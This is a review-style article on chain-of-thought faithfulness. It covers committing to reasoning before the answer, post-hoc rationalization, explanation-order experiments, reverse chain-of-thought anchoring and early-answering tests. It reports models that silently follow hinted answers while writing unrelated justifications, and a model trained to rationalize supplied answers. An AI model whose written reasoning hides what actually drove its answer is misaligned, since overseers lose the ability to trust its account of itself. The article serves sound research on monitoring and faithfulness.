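# Committing to a chain of thought before the answer as a check on post-hoc rationalization

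## What committing to reasoning means, and what it is meant to prevent

A large language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Writing them often improves the answer, especially in mathematics, and produces text that a person can read. Committing to a chain of thought means fixing that text before the answer exists, so that neither the model nor anyone else can change it afterwards. The hope is that the text will then show why the model answered as it did, because there was no answer yet for it to justify.

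People already read chains of thought as explanations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. About 21.7 percent relied on the written reasoning as an account of what the model was doing, either in their main method or in an argument about safety.

Suppose a prompt asks which of four events is a chemical reaction: (A) ice melting, (B) sand settling in water, (C) iron rusting or (D) glass breaking. The user adds, "I think it's B, but I'm not sure." Without that remark, the model correctly answers C. With it, the model writes that settling sand forms a new layer, that forming something new is the mark of a chemical reaction, and that the answer is therefore B. The reasoning doesn't mention the user's opinion.

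It seems that the remark decided the answer and the chemistry came afterwards. That would be post-hoc rationalization, which is reasoning written to justify an answer that something else had already determined. The text lacks faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of the term from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, for whom a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

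The behavior in this invented example is common. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favored a particular option, and looked at the cases where three small open models switched to the hinted option. For every model, dataset and type of hint, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in at least 80 percent of those cases. The figure is rough because the automated judge that checked for acknowledgements had low precision and recall. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), also found models rationalizing unstated biases on naturally worded prompts with no planted hint.

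Much of the idea of using written reasoning as a safeguard comes from Tamera Lanham, who proposed "externalized reasoning oversight" in 2022. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) quotes her proposal to "force a language model to think out loud" and oversee the model through what it wrote. Her plan needed tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, models that would pass those tests, and tools to scan the text and block an output when the reasoning behind it looked bad. The scanning tools are of little use without the tests of authenticity. A scanner that reads our model's argument about sand will find a mistake in chemistry but no sign that the model was deferring to the user.

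### Two routes from the question to the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. When the reasoning comes before the answer, the product splits into two parts:

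p(reasoning, answer | question) = p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning)

"Question" here means the whole prompt, including the user's remark. If q, r and a stand for the question, reasoning and answer, the first term is p(r | q), the probability that the model writes that reasoning given the question. The second is p(a | q, r), the probability that it then gives that answer, given the question and the reasoning.

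The question q appears in the second term as well as the first. A causal diagram of the process therefore has arrows from question to reasoning, from reasoning to answer, and directly from question to answer. The direct path exists because each new token can draw on any earlier token, including those in the prompt. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat this path as the main structural source of unfaithful reasoning. They estimate the path's strength by blocking parts of the model's attention, the mechanism through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. Blocking the answer's access to the prompt gives a distribution p(a | r), and blocking its access to the reasoning gives p(a | q). They compare each with the ordinary p(a | q, r).

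Zaman and Srivastava separate the two routes differently, by swapping texts. Applied to the chemistry question, their method starts with the reasoning the model wrote without the remark, which argues for rusting. The direct effect is how much the probability of B rises when the remark is added to the prompt and that reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is how much it rises when the prompt omits the remark but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote under the remark's influence. For the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning they tested never mentioned the professor. An unmentioned suggestion can therefore affect the answer by changing the reasoning, so the remark in the example may have worked partly or entirely through the chemistry argument.

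### Four arrangements

"Committing to the reasoning" could refer to several rules, and the literature has no settled names for them. The classification below runs from the weakest rule to the strongest. It is a convenience and does not come from any one paper.

1. Logged reasoning. Someone stores the text for later reading, and nothing constrains how the model produces its answer. Neither term of the formula changes. The text might even come second, in which case the model draws the answer from p(a | q) and then the reasoning from p(r | q, a).
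2. Reasoning-first. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, with the question still in view. This sets the second term: the answer now comes from p(a | q, r) and not from p(a | q).
3. Frozen reasoning. The model reasons first, and no one may edit or extend the reasoning once the answering step begins. Both terms keep their form. The rule excludes an extra step, p(r′ | q, r, a), in which a revised text r′ replaces the original after the answer is known.
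4. Reasoning-only answering. The answering step sees the frozen reasoning and not the original question. The second term becomes p(a | r), and the direct path is gone.

Only the fourth arrangement removes an arrow from the diagram. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained this way, so that all information about the question had to reach the answering step through a chain of thought of limited length. Strictly applied, the rule requires the answering step to read the chain of thought from scratch, because the internal states a model builds up while writing its reasoning already carry traces of the prompt. Hiding only the prompt's tokens is therefore a weaker measure.

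None of the arrangements on the list affects the first term, because the user's remark is part of q, which the model reads while it reasons. Under reasoning-only answering, the model could still write the same bad argument about sand, and an answering step given only that argument would likely pick B.

### Why coming first is not enough

Ordinary chain of thought already satisfies the third arrangement, or nearly so. By the time the model samples its answer, the reasoning tokens are part of its input and it cannot delete them. The model may correct an error in the next sentence, but the faulty sentence remains. An explicit rule against revision therefore adds something only where the surrounding software allows redrafting or a person could tamper with the record.

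The central difficulty with commitment is that the answer may not depend on the reasoning at all, even though the reasoning is fixed first. Lanham and colleagues write that the model samples its reasoning before its answer, "but this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". In their experiments, the model first wrote its reasoning. The researchers then appended a request for the single most likely answer and read off the probability of each option. The reasoning was effectively frozen before the answer, yet on three of the eight tasks it changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time.

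The formula shows how this can happen. If a model that has seen the user's remark answers B with probability 0.9 whatever reasoning it writes, then p(a = B | q, r) equals 0.9 for every r. The equation still holds exactly and the reasoning still comes first, but replacing the argument about sand with unrelated text would not change the probability of B. Because the reasoning comes first, any influence between the two texts could only run from the reasoning to the answer, but the order doesn't establish that there is any influence.

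### Two kinds of faithfulness

Much of the disagreement about chain of thought comes from confusing two properties, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) call explanatory and causal faithfulness in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. Reasoning is explanatorily faithful if it names the factors that actually influenced the answer, and causally faithful if the answer would have been different had the reasoning been different. Siegel and colleagues introduce causal faithfulness as a requirement beyond explanatory faithfulness, but they also give reasons for measuring the two separately, and in practice each can occur without the other.

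The chemistry question shows both possibilities. Suppose the model answers B immediately and, when the user asks why, truthfully replies that it went along with the user's opinion. This reply is explanatorily faithful, but it is not causally faithful because the answer cannot have depended on text that did not exist yet. Suppose instead that the user's remark leads the model to write a poor argument for B, and the model then bases its answer on that argument. If the argument were reversed, the answer would change too. The text is therefore causally faithful, even though it doesn't mention that the user's remark led the model to argue for B.

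Jia and Mu (2026) limit their claims similarly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They corrupt one step of the reasoning and observe what the model does next. They present this as a test of how tightly the text constrains the answer, and make no claim about whether the text reflects the model's internal computation.

The formal criteria in the literature differ on this point. Jia, Benton and Easley ask that reasoning be sufficient, so that it leaves little uncertainty about the answer (the entropy H(a | r) is low); complete, so that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known (the mutual information I(q; a | r) is close to zero); and necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. A text that ends "so the answer is B" can meet the first two conditions almost automatically, and Lanham and colleagues observe that a chain of thought nearly always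 states its answer in the last few steps. If the answering step also follows the text, the third condition holds too, so our model's argument about sand can meet all three.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. Each step must matter to the conclusion, so a step fails if it could be replaced with its negation without affecting the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must disclose every critical cause of the answer. They also require soundness, meaning correct reasoning by the standards of the field. This fits awkwardly with the rest because, as they concede, a model can reason badly and report it accurately. The missing remark violates the disclosure requirement in particular. That requirement covers only the parts of the model's internal computation that made a difference, not a full transcript.

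Researchers disagree about how much a chain of thought can omit and still be called faithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any plain-language account of a model's computation has to compress it, so a missing hint may show that the reasoning is incomplete, not that it is false. They drew many samples of reasoning for the same question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 samples, this happened nearly 90 percent of the time for one small model, but less than 50 percent of the time for the other two. Extra samples barely helped when the hint was metadata or a mark beside the correct option. The argument is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it is less reassuring for commitment, because the reader gets one fixed text and gains nothing if another sample would have mentioned the hint.

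Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation that repeats the whole prompt word for word would never omit an influential detail, but readers couldn't tell from it which details were influential. The 2026 paper *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* addresses a related problem by counting an explanation as acknowledging a user's suggestion only if it uses the suggestion as a reason for its answer. An explanation that only mentions the suggested option, or argues against it, does not count.

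### A settled answer is a different kind of commitment

"Commitment" is also used in this literature to mean nearly the opposite. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use "pre-committed answer" for an answer the model has determined before the chain of thought begins. "Settled answer" is a less confusing name for this. It is a state inside the model, so detecting it takes experiments on the model's behavior or internal activations, whereas committing to reasoning is a rule that people impose on a text, and anyone can check whether a system obeys it.

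A model can commit to its reasoning before answering and still reason post hoc. If its answer is settled by the end of the prompt, it can write its reasoning first, leave it unedited, and then give the answer it would have given anyway. The reasoning may still be sound. A student who knows the solution on sight may write out a correct derivation, and Lanham and colleagues allow that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. But a teacher who kept the student from changing the derivation would not learn from this whether the student had needed it.

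## Writing the explanation before the answer instead of after it

A researcher can isolate the effect of order by asking the same model the same questions twice, changing only whether the explanation or the answer comes first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the explanation-first design explain-then-predict and the answer-first design predict-then-explain. Predict-then-explain draws the answer from p(a | q) and then the explanation from p(r | q, a).

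Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, point out that explaining before answering and explaining afterward are two ways of factoring the same joint probability, p(r, a | q), of an explanation r and an answer a given a question q. So for any model that explains first, there could in principle be another that answers first and produces the same explanations and answers equally often. Someone with only the finished transcripts couldn't tell the two models apart. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether explanations written first are any more honest.

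### The first comparison

In *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a model had to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). Crowd workers had explained the correct label for each pair in plain English. In one pair labeled as a contradiction, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

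The answer-first system chose a label and then wrote an explanation that began with it. It labeled 83.96 percent of the test pairs correctly. Camburu and colleagues graded its explanations by hand for the 80 of the first 100 pairs that it labeled correctly, and judged 34.68 percent of them correct, giving partial credit for partial explanations. The explanation-first system used two separate networks. One read the pair and wrote an explanation, and the other chose a label from the explanation alone, an early case of reasoning-only answering. Accuracy fell to 81.59 percent for a basic version and 81.71 percent for one with attention, but the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8 and 64.27 percent, respectively.

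Camburu and colleagues took this as a reason to trust that the explanation-first system reached its correct answers for the right reasons. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair could exploit quirks of the dataset to get 66% of labels right, but a similar network got only about 7% of explanations right. This gives their view some support, because correct explanations are evidently harder to produce by shortcuts.

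The systems also differed in ways other than order. The researchers tuned the answer-first system for accurate labels and the explanation-first system for its explanations, and the version with the best explanations had an attention mechanism that the answer-first system lacked.

The wording of an explanation often gives away the label. A network trained to guess the label from a human explanation, without seeing either sentence, was right 96.83 percent of the time. For example, an explanation containing "does not imply" usually belongs to a neutral pair. The first network could therefore choose a label and write an explanation in the matching style, and the second network could infer the label from that style. The final label would then depend entirely on the explanation, but the explanation could still be a rationalization. The crowd workers who wrote the explanations used for training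 had also seen the label before they wrote.

Jang and Lukasiewicz made a cleaner comparison by building both orders from the same pretrained model, T5, and letting the explanation-first version see the question when it answered. On e-SNLI, that version was right 89.22 percent of the time, against 90.81 percent for answer-first. On a set of five-choice commonsense questions, the gap was much larger, at 46.93 against 57.74 percent. Most of that gap arose because the answering model was trained on human explanations but tested on machine-written ones. After training on machine-written explanations, it reached 90.34 percent on e-SNLI and 55.94 percent on the commonsense questions.

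They also trained classifiers to guess the correct answer from the generated explanations alone. On the same commonsense questions, the classifiers were right 57.99 percent of the time with explanations written after the answer and 36.15 percent with explanations written before it. Jang and Lukasiewicz consider this link between explanation and answer necessary for an explanation to be faithful. But a text written to support a known answer would also have this link, so the result is weak evidence about which order produces more honest explanations.

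### Whether the explanation names what moved the answer

Siegel and colleagues (2025) compared explaining before the answer with explaining after it in 75 models from 13 families. They used three sets of commonsense and sentence-comparison questions, including e-SNLI. Their test inserts a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and runs the model again in a fresh context. If the inserted word changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Because most random insertions make nonsense, they had a language model rate how natural the results were and kept the top 5 percent. They then ran 20,000 insertions on each dataset.

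In one example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model must judge whether the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B put 99.8 percent on "neutral". After "building" was changed to "greyish building", it put 93.8 percent on "entailment", meaning that the man is definitely outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish". No reader would have guessed that the color mattered, so the test has to change the input instead of judging how sensible the explanation sounds.

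Siegel and colleagues also count how often explanations mention insertions that changed nothing, so that a model can't score well by repeating the whole question. One of their scores is the correlation between an insertion's effect and whether the explanation mentions it. For another, F-AUROC, they prompt the model for explanations of five different lengths and measure how well mentions separate influential insertions from ones that changed nothing. F-AUROC runs from 0.5, when mentions carry no information, to 1.

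The choice of score matters when comparing the two orders. Influential insertions are rare (only 1.4 percent changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer on one dataset), so correlation penalizes a needless mention far more than an omission, and short explanations score better. A model that has just written an explanation also tends to be more confident in its answer, so fewer insertions have a middling effect. A correlation could differ between the two orders for these reasons alone, while F-AUROC is much less sensitive to them.

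Averaged over datasets and prompts, explaining first typically improved neither accuracy nor faithfulness. Model size mattered more, with larger models in each family giving more faithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues suggest that order made no difference because the models didn't need to reason before answering on these tasks. If p(a | q, r) hardly varies with the explanation r, then moving r ahead of the answer doesn't change what causes the answer.

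These results concern explanatory faithfulness, and they come from ordinary questions, where a model has little incentive to conceal how it reached its answer. Siegel and colleagues note that on such questions the most plausible explanation may also be the true one. The test is also somewhat crude, since it would credit an explanation that mentions a word only to dismiss it, and it covers only adjectives and adverbs.

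Their explanation fits what others have found about accuracy. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label documents and quote the passages that supported the label, both with the label first and with the quotes first. They sampled 300 items from each of five datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

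| Task | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, evidence first | Gemini, label first | Gemini, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 89.7 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 87.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Personal attacks (WikiAttack) | 79.0 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Comparing treatments (Evidence Inference) | 87.0 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| Health claims (HealthFC) | 83.5 | 78.3 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

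Elbakian and Carton found that GPT-4 did significantly better on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC when it gave the label first. They found no significant differences for Gemini. They conclude that order doesn't matter, which fits the Gemini results but slightly overstates the case for GPT-4. Both models are now old, and quoting a passage differs from working through a calculation, where the intermediate steps can help the model reach the answer.

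In a newer experiment, explanations written before the answer scored lower on a test of faithfulness than those written after it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the insertion test to eight open models that read images. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and the score is the correlation between how much the answer probabilities change and whether the explanation mentions the object. Explanations written after the answer averaged 0.303 on one dataset and 0.264 on the other, while reasoning written before the answer averaged 0.200 and 0.129. Answering first scored higher in all 16 pairings of model and dataset. When the researchers kept only the cases where both orders gave the same answer to the original image, the average gap was still 0.110, down from 0.119.

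The result is consistent, but the score is a correlation, which may exaggerate the gap. Step-by-step reasoning tends to run long, and correlation favors short explanations, although a prompt without the step-by-step wording gave similar results. Reasoning first also seems to make the answers less stable. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers ran images through the editor without removing anything. On a scale from 0 to 1, this changed the answer probabilities by 0.079 with reasoning first and by 0.035 with the answer first. Removing an object changed them by 0.138 and 0.096, respectively. More of the change with reasoning first was therefore probably unrelated to the object, which would lower the correlation even if the explanations were equally faithful.

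The experiment also used prompted explanations, with the models' built-in reasoning modes switched off where possible, so it is weak evidence that explaining first makes explanations less faithful. But together with the results from the 75 text models, it is fairly good evidence that explaining first doesn't make them more faithful on questions of this kind.

### When the answer is certainly known first

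In these comparisons, nobody knows what an explanation-first model had already computed before it began to write. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, the model definitely has the answer first, because developers give it both the question and the answer and have it write the reasoning that connects them. They use this reasoning to train a smaller "student" model, since questions with good answers are plentiful but written derivations are scarce. The student therefore learns from p(r | q, a), the distribution of reasoning r given both the question q and the answer a, even though it will have to reason from p(r | q) when it has only the question.

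In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly the known answer shapes the reasoning. They call this anchoring and distinguish three levels of it.

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that turn up in the reasoning, with rarer words counting for more. It ignores words that already appear in the question. In the chemistry example, all the options are in the question, so an argument for settling sand would score zero however closely it followed the answer.
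- Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the next token is to predict when the answer is visible. At each point in the reasoning it takes H(next token | q, reasoning so far) − H(next token | q, a, reasoning so far), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and it averages the differences. If eight next tokens are equally likely without the answer and two are equally likely with it, that point contributes 3 − 1 = 2 bits.
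- Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the finished reasoning gives the answer away. If the answer carries 4 bits of surprise per token given the question alone, and 1 bit once the reasoning is added, the score is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Good reasoning should also make its answer more predictable, so a high score is not proof of rationalization.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tested this instruction, including a version with added threats, on questions from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They compared it with their own remedy, described below. Scores are rescaled against reference texts, including reasoning written without the answer at the low end and the answer itself at the high end.

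| Instruction to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Do not reveal it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few words that gave it away, but it made the writing depend more on the answer from one token to the next. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. If the comparison holds, the model has to keep checking what it writes against the answer to avoid revealing it. This is a reasonable guess about the cause, but the entropy measure shows only that the dependence grew.

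In their own remedy, the model first writes a skeleton, which is a list of steps with labels such as "plan", "infer" and "backtrack" and short descriptions that leave out the results. A step might be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. All three scores fell, and the share of texts that were low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38.0 to 54.8 percent. But the model still sees the answer at both stages, so the method weakens the answer's influence without removing it.

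Students trained on the skeleton-based reasoning also did better, though they could still end up worse than before training. Qwen3-8B initially scored 70.0 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition. Its score fell to 33.3 percent after training on ordinary reverse reasoning, 35.0 percent when the instruction was to hide the answer, and 44.2 percent with a version of the skeleton method in which the models had been fine-tuned to follow the format. Some of the drop occurred because the training data contained little mathematics. A plan might also improve the training text for reasons unrelated to anchoring, so the skeleton method's advantage doesn't show that anchoring caused the harm.

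Peng and colleagues showed two language models the question, the answer and the reasoning, and had them rate how far the answer seemed to drive the reasoning. GPT-5.4's average rating fell from 4.48 for ordinary reverse reasoning to 3.04 for the fine-tuned skeleton method, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings also improved. Under both methods, though, the model had the answer when it wrote the reasoning. This is the most troubling result for someone reading a stored chain of thought, because reasoning written from a known answer can come to look more like a derivation.

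### A model trained to justify supplied answers

A test of the model's behavior might reveal rationalization when the text doesn't. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a model to reason post hoc and checked whether their tests could detect it. They chose three kinds of puzzle: making a string of zeros and ones alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. A small model they used for screening was right 15 to 18 percent of the time without a chain of thought and more than 90 percent of the time with one. Written reasoning clearly helped on these puzzles, unlike on the commonsense questions.

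They fine-tuned two copies of another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on 5,000 examples of each puzzle. The healthy copy was trained to read the question, write a correct chain of thought and then give the answer. The post-hoc copy was trained to produce the same chains of thought and answers, but its prompts stated the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. Only the prompts differed, so the copies could not be told apart by the text they were trained to write.

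The test that separated them, called necessity, compares the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, p₁, with the probability of the same answer when the prompt tells the model not to reason, p₀:

necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

Necessity is about 0.91 if the answer has probability 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.1 without it, and zero if the probability is 0.9 either way. On all three puzzles, the gap between the post-hoc copy and the healthy baseline widened during training, as Liu and colleagues had predicted.

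The test succeeded here, but the case was easy. When the researchers tested the post-hoc copy without its reasoning, they left the correct answer in the prompt, so the model could repeat it. The experiment shows that necessity can detect a model that has been given the answer, but not that it would catch one that had internally settled on an answer to a hard question. A low score also doesn't always indicate a problem, since a model will give the same answer with or without reasoning when the question is easy for it.

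Liu and colleagues also say that reasoning cannot help produce an answer the prompt already contains. This is too strong, because a model could ignore the supplied answer and work the puzzle out, especially if it was trained on valid derivations. Ruling that out requires something like the necessity test.

Writing the reasoning before the answer rules out post-hoc rationalization only if the answer wasn't already available, either in the prompt or inside the model. The post-hoc copy's prompt contained a line that gave the answer away, and freezing its chain of thought before it answered would not have exposed that line. Someone with the full prompt can find such a line by reading it. Checking whether the answer was already available inside the model requires intervening on the model, most simply by stopping it partway through its reasoning and asking for the answer.

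## Cutting the reasoning short to see when the answer stops changing

In an early-answering test, a researcher lets the model write its whole chain of thought and answer. The researcher then cuts the chain to nothing, to its first sentence, to its first two sentences and so on, and asks for an answer after each cut. If the model gives its original answer with only the first two of ten sentences, and again after every later cut, the last eight sentences did not change the answer.

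Suppose a researcher asks a model how much a family of two adults and three children will pay for train tickets. An adult ticket costs $40, children pay half, and the family has a $20 voucher. The model writes four sentences of reasoning and correctly answers $120. The table shows what it answers when the researcher cuts the reasoning short.

| Last sentence the model keeps | Forced answer | Same as final answer? |
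|---|---|---|
| (none) | $180 | No |
| 1. Two adults pay $80. | $180 | No |
| 2. Three children pay $60. | $140 | No |
| 3. Together that makes $140. | $120 | Yes |
| 4. The voucher brings it down to $120. | $120 | Yes |

The usual summary of such results is the area over the curve. The curve plots whether the forced answer matched the final one (0, 0, 0, 1 and 1) against the share of the chain kept (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), with straight lines joining the points. The area under it is 0.125 for the rise between the second and third sentences plus 0.25 for the last quarter, or 0.375, so the area over it is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. A model that gave $120 from the start would score 0, and one that reached it only with the last sentence would score 0.875. The score for a whole task is the average over many chains. A higher score means that the model needed more of its reasoning to reach its final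 answer.

### The first measurements

Lanham and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned as a chat assistant. They drew 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains were short by current standards, averaging four sentences.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
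| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder grade-school science) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
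| ARC Easy (easier grade-school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

On AQuA, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time, and the answers it gave when cut short seldom matched its final answer until the last two sentences of reasoning. On ARC Easy, the same model nearly always gave the same answer with or without reasoning. How much of a chain is post hoc therefore depends heavily on the question, which a single figure for a model would not show.

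The scores had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy, so reasoning can evidently change answers without making them better. LogiQA had the second-highest score, although reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point. HellaSwag and MMLU had the same score, but reasoning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag and raised it on MMLU.

The scores follow accuracy *without* reasoning much more closely. That accuracy rises with each row down the table, except at TruthfulQA. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is likely because a model relies on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. When they inserted mistakes into the reasoning instead of cutting it short, the tasks ranked in almost the same order.

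To see whether model size matters, they used a version of the test that takes less compute, comparing only the answers given with no reasoning and with all of it. Reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. On six tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers more often than models of any other size, including smaller ones, which may have been too weak to make use of reasoning. The researchers then had models add up 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. Reasoning changed the answer less often in larger models and on easier sums. They concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best available, especially for easy tasks.

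### Whether the score measures faithfulness

This advice makes sense only if the score measures faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison of answers with and without reasoning on three families of open models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, but did not repeat the full test, which cuts the reasoning sentence by sentence. It found a similar pattern: reasoning seemed to affect the answers less in the largest models and, in one family, also in the smallest.

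The result for the smallest models was mostly an artifact. A weak model may pick option (A) on nearly every question, so its answers match with and without reasoning. The comparison then counts the reasoning as post hoc, though the model has merely ignored the options. The first version of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reordered the options each time, so that a model that always picked (A) no longer appeared to give the same answer. For the smallest model, this lowered the share of matching answers by as much as 73 percentage points. With the options reordered, the share also tracked the model's accuracy closely, at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

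The final version corrects for letter preferences by dividing the share of answers that stay the same with reasoning by the share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled and the model doesn't reason. Suppose a weak model and a strong one both give the same answer with and without reasoning 90 percent of the time. If the weak model also keeps its letter in 90 percent of shuffles, it scores 0.9/0.9 = 1. If the strong model picks the correct option wherever it moves, and so keeps its letter in only 25 percent of shuffles, it scores 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. The corrected score had a strong relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.74), while the uncorrected one had almost none (R² = 0.025).

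Bentham and colleagues argue that a more accurate model shouldn't automatically count as less faithful. They are right about explanatory faithfulness, since post-hoc reasoning can be accurate, but their objection is weaker for causal faithfulness. If an accurate model gives the same answer without its reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning, whatever made it accurate.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared behavioral measures of unfaithfulness with human labels of individual chains of thought. When the model's answer was correct, the measures separated faithful from post-hoc reasoning modestly well, scoring 0.63 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the answer was wrong, none of them did detectably better than chance, and 69 percent of the chains labeled unfaithful came with wrong answers. The labels are also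 judgments, since annotators can't see the model's computation, but the result is another reason not to treat a behavioral score as a direct measure of faithfulness.

### Where the answer settles in longer chains

Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so researchers now ask where in the text the answer settles. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence. If A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aᵢ is the answer after sentence i, the last change comes right after sentence

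t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }.

In the train example, t* is 2 because the answer last changes between the second and third sentences. Averaged over four kinds of task, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point on only 32 percent of questions. Its answer stayed the same throughout on 97.7 percent of questions that required choosing a software tool, but on only 19.4 percent of mathematics problems with numerical answers. The paper's title therefore fits tool selection much better than mathematics.

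Even in mathematics, though, about 43 percent of the same model's reasoning tokens came after the last change in its answer. On harder tests, including competition mathematics from 2026, the share ranged from 32 to 67 percent. *Settle* (2026) reports that on a standard set of mathematics problems, 84 to 88 percent of chains reached a correct answer early, typically after 19 to 32 percent of the text, and kept it.

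*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that fewer than 4 percent of the answers a model eventually got right were available after its first reasoning step, and that accuracy rose gradually along the chain. This doesn't contradict the other results, since an answer can be unavailable after the first step and still settle well before the last.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence at which the answer becomes stable. They tested three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. After each sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence, meaning the probability of whichever answer it then favored:

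pᵢ = maxₐ P(a | question, first i sentences)

The settling point is the sentence that raises this confidence the most, or the i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. If p₀ to p₄ in the train example were 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.95, the third sentence would be the settling point because it raises confidence by 0.45. Scalena and colleagues call this point the "commitment boundary".

A large jump in confidence could favor an answer that the model later drops. To check for this, they set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of it, here 0.65. An answer with confidence above the threshold counts as an intermediate guess if it differs from the final answer. Such guesses were common before the settling point and almost absent after it. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second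 largest, so the change was usually abrupt.

The point at which the answer stopped changing depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning tokens, but gpt-oss-20b reached it only after 43 to 68 percent. Both models kept writing after that point, often in language that sounds like doubt or rechecking.

These figures cover only chains in which reasoning helped. The researchers dropped a chain if the model could answer correctly with no reasoning, or if reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes the clearest cases of post-hoc reasoning, where the model has the answer before it starts to reason. It also means that the probability of the correct answer rises by at least 0.5 over every remaining chain, though not necessarily all at once.

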